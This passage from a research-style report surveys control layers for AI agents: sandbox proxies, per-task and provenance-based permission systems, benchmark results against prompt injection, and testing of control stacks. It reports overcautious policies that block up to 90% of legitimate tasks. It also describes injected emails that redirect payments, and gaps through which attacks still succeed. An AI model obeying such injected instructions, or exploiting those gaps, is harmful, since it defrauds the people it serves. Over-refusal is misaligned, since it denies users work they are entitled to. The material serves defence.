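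To apply those rules, the proxy has to read the request, which is normally encrypted. OpenShell's proxy decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on. This works because OpenShell makes the programs in the sandbox trust a certificate it issues. It fails for some programs, for example when the server requires the program's own certificate. A policy author can exempt those connections, but the proxy then can't check their contents. Sandlock leaves decryption off unless the user asks for it.

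Even when a request is decrypted, OpenShell can't limit the agent's email to recipients at the company's domain. With `protocol: mcp`, the proxy can distinguish `send_email` from `delete_email`, but according to the September schema reference, "tool argument matching is not supported yet", so a rule can't check the recipient. The company can only let the agent write to anyone the mail server accepts or block it from sending email entirely.

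An administrator could write middleware for OpenShell that reads the recipient from each request. OpenShell runs middleware on permitted web requests and, by default, denies a request if the middleware fails. This would work like a tool-call check applied to the web request, without access to the conversation behind the message.

File rules are limited in the same way. Landlock can give the agent read-only access to a folder of contracts, but it can't stop the agent from reading the wrong client's contract in that folder or quoting it in an email that every other rule permits.

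### Which limits belong at which layer

Wang and Zheng's rule for Sandlock is to enforce each policy at the earliest point where it can be decided soundly. The same rule works for dividing limits between a sandbox and a tool-call check. The sandbox should enforce every limit it can check without information about the task: which folders the agent may open, which programs may use the network, which servers they may contact, and where credentials may go. These limits should hold for every task, including one an attacker has taken over.

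A limit belongs at the tool call if it depends on an argument's meaning or on who asked for the action. Examples are limits on the recipient's domain, the size of a payment, or whether a message contains salary data. Rules about tool names and types of web request can go at either the tool call or the proxy. The proxy can apply them to connections that the host's check misses, as long as it inspects the traffic and runs in `enforce` mode.

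The company also has to combine the two layers correctly. Suppose the host checks each recipient but shares one sandbox with the agent's shell commands and a mail token. The network rule has to let the host contact the mail server. Because OpenShell also accepts programs launched by a listed program, shell commands that the host starts can contact the server too. The recipient check doesn't cover those commands, because it applies only to the host's own tool calls.

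A safer design would put the recipient check and the mail credential in a gateway outside the sandbox, and list that gateway as the agent's only route to the mail server. The sandbox then ensures that the agent's mail goes through the recipient check.

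## Can permissions depend on the task, the source of the data or earlier actions?

Suppose the company's email agent can also make payments with a tool called `send_money`. An employee asks it to pay the bill in a file named `december-bill.txt`, so it has to read the file and pay the account named there. The agent then reads an email in which a stranger asks it to send the same amount to a different account. Both payments would use `send_money`, but only the payment to the account in the bill is acceptable, because the employee told the agent to use that file.

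A fixed list of permitted tools can't allow one of the two payments and block the other, because it either permits `send_money` or doesn't. The company could list approved accounts instead, but then the agent couldn't pay a new supplier until an administrator updated the list. This problem is fairly common in tests. AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, pairs users' tasks with attacks. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) found that in 85 of the 629 pairs, the attack used only tools that the user's task also needed. Among the banking tasks, this was true of 42 of 144 pairs.

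Researchers have tried writing new permissions for each task, labelling the source of each argument, and making permissions depend on what the agent has already done. Most of their prototypes combine at least two of these ideas.

### Permissions written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives every task its own policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. A condition can require an exact value, a number within a limit or text that matches a pattern. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches no rule.

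A language model writes the policy and revises it as the agent works. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The model reads the request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes to allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting messages. This adds permissions, so someone has to approve it.
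3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow messages only to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow `send_email`, Progent again requires approval.

Progent checks whether a policy update adds permissions. An update is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. There are too many possible calls to check one by one, so Progent uses Z3, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions), to search for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the update takes effect.

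This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the updates. Deciding what to approve is still difficult, because the legitimate request in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both come from the text of an email. Refusing everything that originates in an email would stop the task. Progent's approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

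Progent also limits how often the model reads untrusted text while working on the policy. The model first decides whether the latest tool call could require a policy update, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result only if so.

### Labels that record where a value came from

A policy written for the task doesn't fully solve the problem of the December bill, because the employee's request doesn't contain the account number. *NOMOS*, an October 2026 paper about a rival system, reports this weakness in a new test of Progent, in which sixteen attacks still succeeded. Twelve were against two tasks, one to pay a bill "like last month" and the other to pay a bill in a named file. The other four were against refund tasks, in which the recipient's details come from the transaction history.

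A provenance label records where a value came from, so a rule can accept an account number from a bill and refuse one from a stranger's email. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). One model turns the user's request into a program, a separate model processes untrusted text, and a special interpreter tracks the source of every value. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) wrote its own policies to test CaMeL and labelled individual fields of each tool's results.

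Most of CaMeL's protection against attacks comes from those policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, none succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer of its tasks.

#### AgentCap: labels on fields

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, add provenance labels to an ordinary agent by checking its MCP calls. Under their system, published in November 2026, an agent has no standing permission to use a tool. It has to request a capability, a signed token that permits a particular action for a short time. A rule for payments could look like this:

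```
grant send_money {
  action: write
  resource: "company_account/payments"
  intent: [pay_supplier]
  requires: [read_bill]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must state a purpose from the `intent` list and must already hold a valid token for `read_bill`. A gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. Stating a purpose prevents the agent from reusing the token for another purpose, but it isn't evidence of good intentions, because the model states the purpose itself.

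The `bound_params` line turns on the provenance check for the recipient. The policy's author marks the user's request and selected fields in the company's systems as trusted, and free text from documents and messages as untrusted. AgentCap refuses the payment if the account number appears only in untrusted sources. If the number is also in the user's request, the payment can go ahead.

These labels belong to fields and don't change with the task. If the company's bills arrive as text files, their contents count as untrusted, and AgentCap would block payment of the December bill even though the employee requested it. The author could mark the files as trusted, but then any bill that reached the folder could direct a payment.

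#### ToolFence: labels chosen for the task

ToolFence, first published in September 2026 and revised in November, decides which source to trust after reading the user's request. Before the agent reads any outside text, an isolated model turns the request into a plan. It sees only the request and tool descriptions that the host has reviewed. For each argument of each permitted tool, the plan sets one of three conditions:

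- **Attested:** the argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the argument must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool during this session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because the argument has no bearing on security.

For the December bill, the recipient would have to be a value derived from the tool that reads the file. The account number in the stranger's email came from a different tool, so ToolFence would refuse it. Ordinary code makes this comparison without calling a model.

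The plan can omit a step that turns out to be necessary, such as searching a folder for the bill. ToolFence then uses another isolated model to check whether the user's request justifies the extra permission. The model's input includes the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the proposed values. If the model approves the permission, the agent has to propose the call again, and ToolFence checks the actual values.

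A provenance label cannot show whether the bill is genuine. If a fraudster has replaced the account number inside the file, the value still comes from the source the employee chose. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently designed systems had trouble with cases like this, in which a document directs a payment, and suggests that this is a limit of data-flow tracking in general. CaMeL's designers exclude such cases from the attacks it is meant to stop.

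### Rules about earlier actions

An AgentCap policy can forbid a harmful combination of permitted actions, such as a database query and a Slack post that together leak a customer list. Each permission belongs to one or more groups, and AgentCap won't issue a token if the agent would then hold permissions from two groups that the policy keeps apart. This also blocks the agent when a user has a legitimate reason to post customer figures to a private channel, so policy writers have to choose the groups carefully.

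Such rules can also interfere with each other. AgentCap includes an analyser that lists, before a policy is deployed, which permissions an agent could hold together. It found the same kind of mistake in a customer-service policy and the banking policy, both of which security researchers had written by hand for their own system. In the customer-service policy, which has eight permissions, no agent could ever use `delete_customer` because one rule required another permission first and a second rule prohibited holding both.

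AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refused or suspicious call reduces it by 30%. If the score falls below 0.3, AgentCap revokes all of the agent's permissions. Three such calls are enough, since they lower the score to 0.27, and normal calls restore it very slowly. Even a non-malicious agent would lose its access if it misinterpreted a rule and tried three forbidden calls in a row.

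ToolFence tracks the stage of a task and how many times the agent has used each permission. Li and colleagues model this as a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which a step can occur only when the required tokens are in place. A call goes ahead only if all four parts of this condition hold:

$$\text{stage is right} \land \text{tool and effect match} \land \text{arguments match} \land \text{uses left} > 0$$

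A successful payment uses up its permission, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to make the same payment twice.

The team assembled 285 unauthorised calls to test what each check contributes. Checking only the tool stopped 31 of them, checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23, checking the stage stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of uses stopped another 113. The history rules stopped many more calls than the provenance labels, but the researchers had themselves added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the set, so the difference doesn't show that history rules are more important. The figures show that the checks work on such calls, but give little indication of how often attackers attempt them. The five calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

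### Policies over structured records

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) puts the task, the source of the data and the session's history into one record and applies fixed rules to it. Each field of the record is limited to a few values. One field shows whether the task permits the tool, another gives the source of an argument, and a third records whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval.

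In ActGov, ordinary code fills in any field it can read directly from the tool call or session. A model fills in fields that require understanding text, but it can only choose from the listed values. ActGov derives the remaining fields by combining others with AND, OR and NOT.

The policy has three layers. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs. Hard invariants, such as a ban on network requests that originate in untrusted text, apply to every task. Procedural obligations require an extra step in doubtful cases, such as when the source of an argument is uncertain.

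A language model drafts these rules before deployment, using descriptions of the tools, records of normal tasks, and attacks that earlier drafts failed to stop. Z3 then searches for any combination of field values for which the draft would break a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the draft. An administrator confirms the final version, and ActGov doesn't change it while the agent runs.

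The search is complete because the records have a limited number of possible values, but it covers only the rules. If the model that fills in the record labels a stranger's account number as the user's own, ActGov will apply a verified rule to incorrect data.

### Results

The table gives the AgentDojo results reported by each system's designers. "Clean" tasks have no attack. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

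| System | Agent's model | Attack success rate | Clean tasks completed | Added time | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | — | Yes |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | Down 3.1 points | Under 0.2 ms per check | — |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms per check | — |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 63% per task | Yes |
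| ActGov | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | — | — |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the teams used different models and sets of attacks. Some newer models resist most of these attacks without added defenses. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, only 6.1% of attacks succeeded without ActGov, and adding ActGov lowered task completion by about 12 percentage points. A company might reasonably accept that loss for an agent that makes payments but not for one that only sorts mail.

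In Progent's main tests, the approver accepted every expansion, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing in those runs, and the improvement came entirely from the policies GPT-4o wrote. With the initial policy and no updates, the attack success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, it was 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so this review might be practical for sensitive tasks.

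Progent did slightly less well on Agent Security Bench (ASB), where it cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell these tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, and didn't change them after testing began, so they couldn't fit the rules to the results. But they knew which tasks the agent would receive. A company usually doesn't, so AgentCap would probably block more legitimate work in practice. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the attack success rate with GPT-4o fell only from 23.2% to 8.6%. The attacks that still worked targeted the agent's written answer,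 used an argument the policy didn't protect, or passed through a field without a label. Each figure comes from a single run.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks and measured the effect of removing parts of it. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% against the full system to 24.0% without the checks on arguments. Removing the model that reviews missing permissions had almost no effect on security. However, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than with no defence, evidently because a fixed plan made before the task starts is too rigid.

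ToolFence performed worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that develop over many steps. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attacks' success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which was still the best result among the eleven defences tested with that model. Li and colleagues explain that a malicious action can look like a necessary part of the task by the time the reviewer considers it.

The systems differ in delay mainly because some make extra model calls. AgentCap's policy engine makes no model calls and takes microseconds. In ToolFence's tests on 200 AgentDojo cases, the average task took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

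### What happened when others tested Progent

Progent is the only one of the four that several other groups have tested. They mostly confirmed that it improves security, but found that the agent completed fewer tasks with it, a drop that the original paper largely did not find.

| Test on AgentDojo | Agent's model | Attack success rate | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | — | 46.5% → 5.6% | Down 16.7 points |
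| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | — | About 81% → 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0.2% | 85.7% → 51.0% |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the loss to overly narrow rules. The model often allows only the argument values it can predict from the user's request, so Progent blocks legitimate calls that use other values.

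The loss is larger on less predictable tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The agent completed 76.7% of clean tasks without a defence, 60.0% with ActGov and 21.7% with Progent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands. The adaptation gave no measurable security benefit, and the agent completed 64–75% fewer tasks on three of the four models with data. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, and Progent's design assumes structured tool calls.

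All of these groups except the *INFUSE* team were presenting a rival defence, so they had little reason to tune Progent carefully. The set-up can also matter a lot. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in Zhang and colleagues' adaptation, whereas *NOMOS* cites losses of 3 to 32 points in CaMeL's own AgentDojo evaluation. Still, three separate teams found that Progent reduced task completion more than its designers had reported, which is reasonably strong evidence.

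According to *NOMOS*, Progent's public code reproduces only the automatic version, so others can't use it to repeat the 0% result obtained with human review. No independent tests of ToolFence, AgentCap or ActGov are known. Li and colleagues have released ToolFence's code, but no public code is known for the other two.

### Who writes the policy, and how often it is wrong

Each of these systems makes its final decision with fixed rules, which their designers present as a major advantage. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based checker, points out that deterministic decisions are not necessarily correct. A wrong rule or a missing exception produces the same wrong answer every time.

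The person or model that writes the rules can greatly reduce how many legitimate tasks an agent completes. Zhang and colleagues had three models write ActGov policies without human review, then tested all the policies with the same agent. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under each model's policies. The agent completed 53.3% of the tasks that contained no attack under DeepSeek-v4-pro's policies, but only 31.7% and 28.3% under those of the other two models.

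A policy can also fail when the agent's work changes. ActGov's policy for AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks that contained no attack, compared with 60% under a policy developed for AgentDyn. The AgentDojo policy refused most of what it hadn't been written for. Refusing too much is safer than letting attacks through, but a company would probably turn off a policy that kept its agent from completing 90% of its tasks.

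Other studies compare generated policies directly with correct ones. They concern ordinary access control, such as which employees may open which records, so they give only a rough idea of how well a model would write permissions for an agent's task:

- *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gave a model 372 access-control requirements. When the model wrote the policy directly, fewer than one in six were fully correct. Most often it wrote no usable policy at all.
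- *AutoCedar* (2026) found that direct generation matched the correct Cedar policy in 132 of 200 cases. When a person first reviewed a plan and a verifier checked each draft against it, the figure rose to 178.
- *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) had a model infer nine rules from records of past access decisions. Across ten runs, it recovered between 56% and 100% of them. The resulting policies wrongly granted fewer than 1% of the requests set aside for testing.

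In the study of 372 requirements, the directly written policies included all the necessary deny rules in only three of eight cases, and they included the condition that users may act only on their own records in only two of five. These samples are tiny, but the omissions matter more than the averages because a missing ownership condition could let one employee change another's salary record.

Checking the file's format won't catch such mistakes. *Reparo* (2026) used error messages from a validator to help models repair their policies, after which 99–100% were valid. It separately measured whether the policies made the right decisions. In *AutoCedar*, every wrong policy from a completed run correctly followed a plan that contained the mistake. That suggests a person's time is better spent reviewing a short plan than reading the generated code.

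Progent also accepts generic policies, which a person writes and which stay the same for every task. Progent applies them first, and a rule generated by the model can't allow a call that a generic policy forbids. A company could use a generic policy to forbid payments above a certain amount and let the model write narrower rules for each bill. If the model made a mistake, the agent might pay the wrong account, but the loss on each payment wouldn't exceed the limit.

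## What do the projects' own test suites check?

A control stack can have bugs like any other software. The validator might accept a broken file, or the host might run a tool call that the engine denied. Developers look for such bugs with automated tests, which are small programs that run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. They usually rerun the tests whenever someone changes the code, so they can also find out if the change broke something that used to work.

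Different kinds of test find different bugs. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which reportedly has more than 13,000 tests, uses most of the kinds below.

### Unit tests

A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. McPact, a small Rust project that turns command-line programs into MCP tools, keeps its manifest validator and the validator's unit tests in the same file. Many of the tests start with a valid manifest, change one thing and check that the validator rejects the result. One test changes a tool's declared authority from "Analyze" to "Destroy" without adding an approval requirement. Others make a tool's command start a shell, or set the wrong schema version.

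These are negative tests, which check that software refuses what it should refuse. A control stack needs many of them, because a validator that accepted every file would pass any test that used only valid files.

Two of McPact's tests check that, by default, a tool doesn't inherit environment variables, which often contain passwords. A tool's manifest can override this default. Both tests would fail if a developer changed the default by accident. Such tests are valuable because changing a default affects every user who never set the option, even if their own files stay the same.

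Unit tests run quickly and show roughly where a fault is. But they check each component separately, so the validator and the policy engine can both pass their tests even if the host never loads the policy.

### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks one requirement of a written specification. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, an undated page for version 1.0 of the toolkit's specifications, describes nine test files, one for each specification. It groups them into three levels, each of which includes the one before:

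| Level | Specifications | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Policy engine, audit log | An error during policy evaluation produces a deny |
| Standard | Adds identity, the MCP gateway, messages between agents, and framework adapters | An agent can't receive more trust than the agent that delegated work to it |
| Advanced | Adds execution rings, fast-path decisions and reliability | The software checks and logs every move between rings |

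Each test's name includes the section of the specification it covers, so a failure points to the requirement that the software breaks.

The often-repeated figure of 992 conformance tests for ten specifications is unconfirmed. It appears in *microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit*, an unofficial page that describes version 3.7.0, but the page itemises only six of the specifications, with 719 tests between them. Microsoft's page has nine specifications and gives no total. If the itemised counts are right, the policy engine has 68 tests, the fewest of the six, and the audit log has 157.

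Microsoft's conformance levels also look inconsistent. Microsoft lists its TypeScript and .NET software development kits (SDKs) at the Standard level, which covers six specifications. But the same table lists tests for only three specifications for the TypeScript SDK and two for the .NET SDK. Neither list includes the audit tests, which even the Baseline level requires. Either the table is incomplete or the two SDKs don't meet the requirements for the Standard level. Only the Python SDK is listed with all nine test files.

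Other organisations can claim conformance by running the tests themselves, linking to the results and naming at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. Microsoft lists four that have. Its conformance page also cites a score of 25 out of 25 against a separate standard, the Agentic Trust Framework. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), which covers version 3.1.0, describes this as an internal self-assessment, not a third-party audit. At least five of the 25 requirements counted as met are marked as partial in the same document.

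An engine can pass every test and still be unsafe, because the specification itself may be unsafe. For example, an engine that denied everything when no policies were loaded would be safer than one that followed Microsoft's May draft, but it wouldn't conform to the draft.

Second, some requirements are too broad for any set of examples to verify. The first Baseline requirement is that the toolkit must intercept every tool call, with no way around the check. A test can show that the toolkit intercepts a particular call, but showing that no call can bypass the check would take an argument about the whole program, which is closer to a formal proof.

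The suite currently requires exactly five verdicts: `ALLOW`, `DENY`, `MODIFY`, `STEP_UP` and `DEFER`. ACS has a different set, so when it becomes the toolkit's policy layer, someone will also have to rewrite the tests or translate the verdicts.

McPact requires a package labelled "Verified" to include conformance tests, a file of recorded requests that someone can replay against the finished MCP server. The validator once accepted any file with the right name, but it now rejects an empty or malformed one. It still doesn't replay the requests, which takes a separate command, so the server in a "Verified" package may never have passed the replay.

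### Parity tests across programming languages

A company with one agent written in Python and another in .NET may expect the same manifest to have the same effect on both. A parity test gives each SDK the same input and checks that the outputs match.

The ACS tests use fixtures, which are stored snapshots of an agent's situation. Microsoft stated in June 2026 that the .NET and Rust SDKs had to return the same verdict for each snapshot to pass. If the Rust SDK denied the email to the outside consultant and the .NET SDK allowed it, the test would fail.

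The parity tests check less than they seem to, because the ACS SDKs all use the same Rust engine. The Python, Node and .NET versions are thin layers that convert data for it. Parity tests can find a conversion mistake, such as a missing value that one language turns into an empty string. But if the engine has a bug, every SDK will return the same wrong verdict and the tests will pass. A fixture can reveal that bug only if it also includes the correct verdict, which someone must have worked out independently.

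Agreement between programs is stronger evidence when different people wrote them separately. openagp's *Conformance Test Suite* is a Go tool for the Agent Governance Protocol, a small project whose test repository had only two commits. The tool's output has to match that of the project's Python and TypeScript SDKs byte for byte. This strict standard makes sense for signed records because two programs can write the same JSON fields in a different order, and a signature made for one version won't match the other. The tests check the format and signatures of records, so passing them all wouldn't show that any agent obeyed its policy.

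### Integration tests with agent frameworks

An integration test checks that separate pieces work together. For the email agent, a developer could install the real agent framework, replace the model with a script that always proposes a message to the consultant, and use a fake mail server that counts the messages it receives. The test passes only if the count is zero.

This test covers the connection between the framework and the control stack, which unit tests of the policy engine miss. When Microsoft's toolkit launched, Help Net Security reported that it attached to LangChain through callback handlers and to CrewAI through task decorators. Both let a framework run outside code. If a new version of the framework stopped calling that code before certain tools run, the policy engine would still pass all its tests, because nothing in the engine had changed.

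In tests, developers often replace the system their code connects to with a stand-in, called a mock. A mock mail server is useful because it prevents the test from sending a real message by accident. Mocking a framework is riskier, because the mock behaves the way the developer believes the framework does, so the test can miss bugs caused by a wrong belief.

ACS has a built-in policy type called `test`, which stands in for real rules. A host's developer could use it to produce each verdict in turn and check how the host responds. This would catch a host that blocks a message when the verdict is deny but sends the original text when the verdict is transform.

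Another simple check is the "smoke test" that the Agent Governance Toolkit describes for the Python, Node and .NET versions of ACS. It installs the finished package in a temporary project and evaluates one case that should be allowed and one that should be denied. Two cases reveal little about the rules, but they show that the package loads and can return both answers. Such a test could probably have caught the problem on 22 April, when Microsoft released a JavaScript package without its encryption module, although the project already had thousands of tests.

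Sandboxes need integration tests on several kinds of computer. In May 2026, for example, OpenShell could run an agent without Landlock, but a developer who tested it only on a recent kernel would never have seen this happen.

### Fuzzing

In the tests described so far, a person chooses the inputs. A fuzzer generates large numbers of random or damaged inputs and runs the software on them to find crashes and other failures that nobody thought to test for.

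Microsoft's *Security Hardening* lists seven parts of the toolkit that it fuzzes:

| Part | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Policy parser | Malformed policy files |
| MCP scanner | Malicious tool descriptions |
| Prompt guard | Adversarial prompts |
| Trust scores | Extreme or unusual values |
| Audit log | Stress on the chain of linked records |
| Agent identity | Malformed identifiers and keys |
| Budget scheduler | Extreme requests for resources |

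The policy parser is a sensible target for testing because it reads files from outside the program, and a typo in one of them shouldn't disable the rules. The budget scheduler is another, since an advisory for the toolkit concerned an input-validation flaw in a budget limit. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 2.1.0.

A basic fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs, so it would miss a parser that ignored a damaged rule without reporting an error and allowed everything. To find such failures, the developer has to give the fuzzer a property that should always hold, such as "an unreadable policy never produces an allow". The list states each target's purpose but not the properties it checks, so it doesn't show how many of them the fuzzing would find.

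Microsoft's example configuration runs the fuzzer for five minutes on each proposed change. That is enough to catch a crude mistake in new code, but rare combinations of inputs can take much longer to find. The tutorial also leaves fuzzing out of the checks it recommends requiring before a change is accepted.

### Why the number of tests says little

The toolkit had more than 9,500 tests when Microsoft launched it in April 2026. The unofficial page lists more than 13,000 for version 3.7.0, from shortly before the June reorganisation. If both figures are right, the project added about 3,500 tests in roughly two months. The increase suggests that its developers take testing seriously, but it is poor evidence of how well the toolkit protects people.

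The toolkit launched with 9,500 tests while its execution rings were still placeholder code. Microsoft did not fix the authorization bypasses until version 4.0.0, by which time the test count had reportedly passed 13,000.

The total number of tests also depends on how a project counts them. If a developer runs one test with a hundred different email addresses, some tools report a hundred tests. The total includes tests for every part of the product, and tests of features such as compliance reports don't show whether a deny verdict stops an email from being sent.

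#### One mistake that simple tests miss

Suppose the company upgrades its mail tool so that one call can have several recipients. Someone now has to rewrite the rule that compared a single address with the company's domain. The new rule should allow a message only if every recipient is internal:

```rego
verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  every address in input.policy_target.value.to {
    endswith(address, "@ourcompany.example")
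  }
}
```

A tired author could easily write this instead:

```rego
verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  some address in input.policy_target.value.to
  endswith(address, "@ourcompany.example")
}
```

The second version allows a message if at least one recipient is internal. Both versions are valid Rego, and both deny by default. They give these verdicts:

| Recipients | "Every" version | "Some" version |
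|---|---|---|
| Priya | Allow | Allow |
| The consultant | Deny | Deny |
| Priya and Sam | Allow | Allow |
| Priya and the consultant | Deny | Allow |
| Nobody | Allow | Deny |

Tests with a single recipient pass for both versions, no matter how many different addresses they cover. Only the test with a mixed list of recipients fails for the faulty version.

The last row may also surprise the author. The "every" version allows a message with no recipients, because an empty list contains no address that breaks the rule. The mail server would probably reject the message anyway, but to write the test, the author has to decide what should happen.

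#### Coverage and mutation testing

Rule coverage is the share of a policy's rules that at least one test uses. For ordinary code, developers usually measure line coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't catch an error in a rule they never use. High coverage is less informative, because a faulty rule can also be fully covered. In the example, one test with Priya and one with the consultant are enough to give the faulty rule 100% line coverage.

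Mutation testing asks a harder question: would the tests notice if the code were wrong? A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The copies are called mutants. If a test that passed on the original fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The score is:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants created}}$$

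For example, one mutant of the correct rule could change "every" to "some", a second could change the default from deny to allow, and a third could remove the comparison with the company's domain. The test with the consultant kills the second and third, since both would let the message out. The first survives both single-recipient tests, so those tests score two out of three, or 67%. Adding the test with the mixed list raises the score to 100%.

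A surviving mutant shows the developer which test is missing, which makes mutation testing more useful than a bare percentage. But it is slow, because the tests have to run again for each mutant, and some mutants can't be killed because they don't change the program's behaviour.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, applied both measures to ten popular open-source agents. They looked at the parts of each host that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a proposed tool call and runs it:

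| Agent | Tests | Thousands of lines of code in the project | Coverage of model-dependent lines | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 194.8 | 54.9% | 41.7% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 851.0 | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 70.9 | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Kimi Code | 595 | 166.3 | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 161.7 | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| Aider | 489 | 20.2 | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| PR-Agent | 478 | 20.9 | 27.1% | 16.9% |
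| SWE-agent | 90 | 12.7 | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| RD-Agent | 75 | 44.5 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 47 | 30.7 | 10.7% | 4.5% |

OpenHands had more than four times as many tests as Kimi Code but a much lower mutation score, which is the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch. Project size doesn't explain the difference. PR-Agent had about 23 tests per thousand lines of code and Kimi Code fewer than four, yet Kimi Code's mutation score was four times as high. Test counts are still somewhat informative, since the three agents with the fewest tests all scored below 25%. Projects also divide their tests differently, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

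On average, the tests caught only 33.6% of the mutants (small faults added deliberately) in the code where the host handles the model's output. If a developer introduced a similar fault there, every test would still pass about two times in three.

Xiong and colleagues found that checks on tool actions and policies, the code closest to a control stack, generally had somewhat better coverage than code that coordinates several agents. They attribute this to the limited range of possible inputs and outcomes, which makes the cases easier to list. The cases should be even easier to list for a policy engine that returns one of five verdicts, but no published mutation score is known for Microsoft's engine or the other control stacks.

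Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a tool that uses a language model to write the missing tests. Its tests found 122 bugs in the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69. When the team tried the tool on 250 past bugs from the projects, its tests detected only 43, though the best existing tool detected just two.

### What developers of agents leave untested

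*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers choose to test. The study covers 39 Python agent frameworks, found on GitHub in June 2025, that had at least 1,000 stars and some tests. It also covers 439 applications built on those frameworks, excluding copies and short-lived projects.

The frameworks contained 15,964 tests and the applications 110,891. The team randomly sampled 377 framework tests and 382 application tests, then manually sorted them by how each test worked and which component it tested.

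Developers mostly tested the predictable parts. Tools and similar resources accounted for 29.7% of the framework tests and 40.1% of the application tests. Together with the code that coordinates workflows, they received more than 70% of all testing effort. The part where the model plans what to do received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in around 1% of tests, about four in each sample.

Hasan and colleagues call the neglect of prompts a blind spot, because a new version of a model can respond differently to the same prompt without any error. They describe the overall pattern as a rational but incomplete response to unpredictable models. The pattern is less worrying for a control stack, which is supposed to work whatever the model outputs and whose main components are predictable enough for traditional tests. It is more worrying for a company that relies on its prompt to prevent forbidden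 messages, because developers test prompts least.

Negative tests made up 27.4% of the framework sample and 22.9% of the application sample, compared with about 8% in earlier research on traditional software. Agent developers therefore seem to check more often that their software handles bad inputs and errors.

The study's figures are less exact than they look. Ten applications contained about 70% of the application tests, and the team sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, so the application figures mostly describe those ten. It was also hard to tell which component a test examined. Two researchers agreed only moderately when they first classified a trial set, and a third had to settle their differences. The data are more than a year old and predate many of the control stacks now in use.

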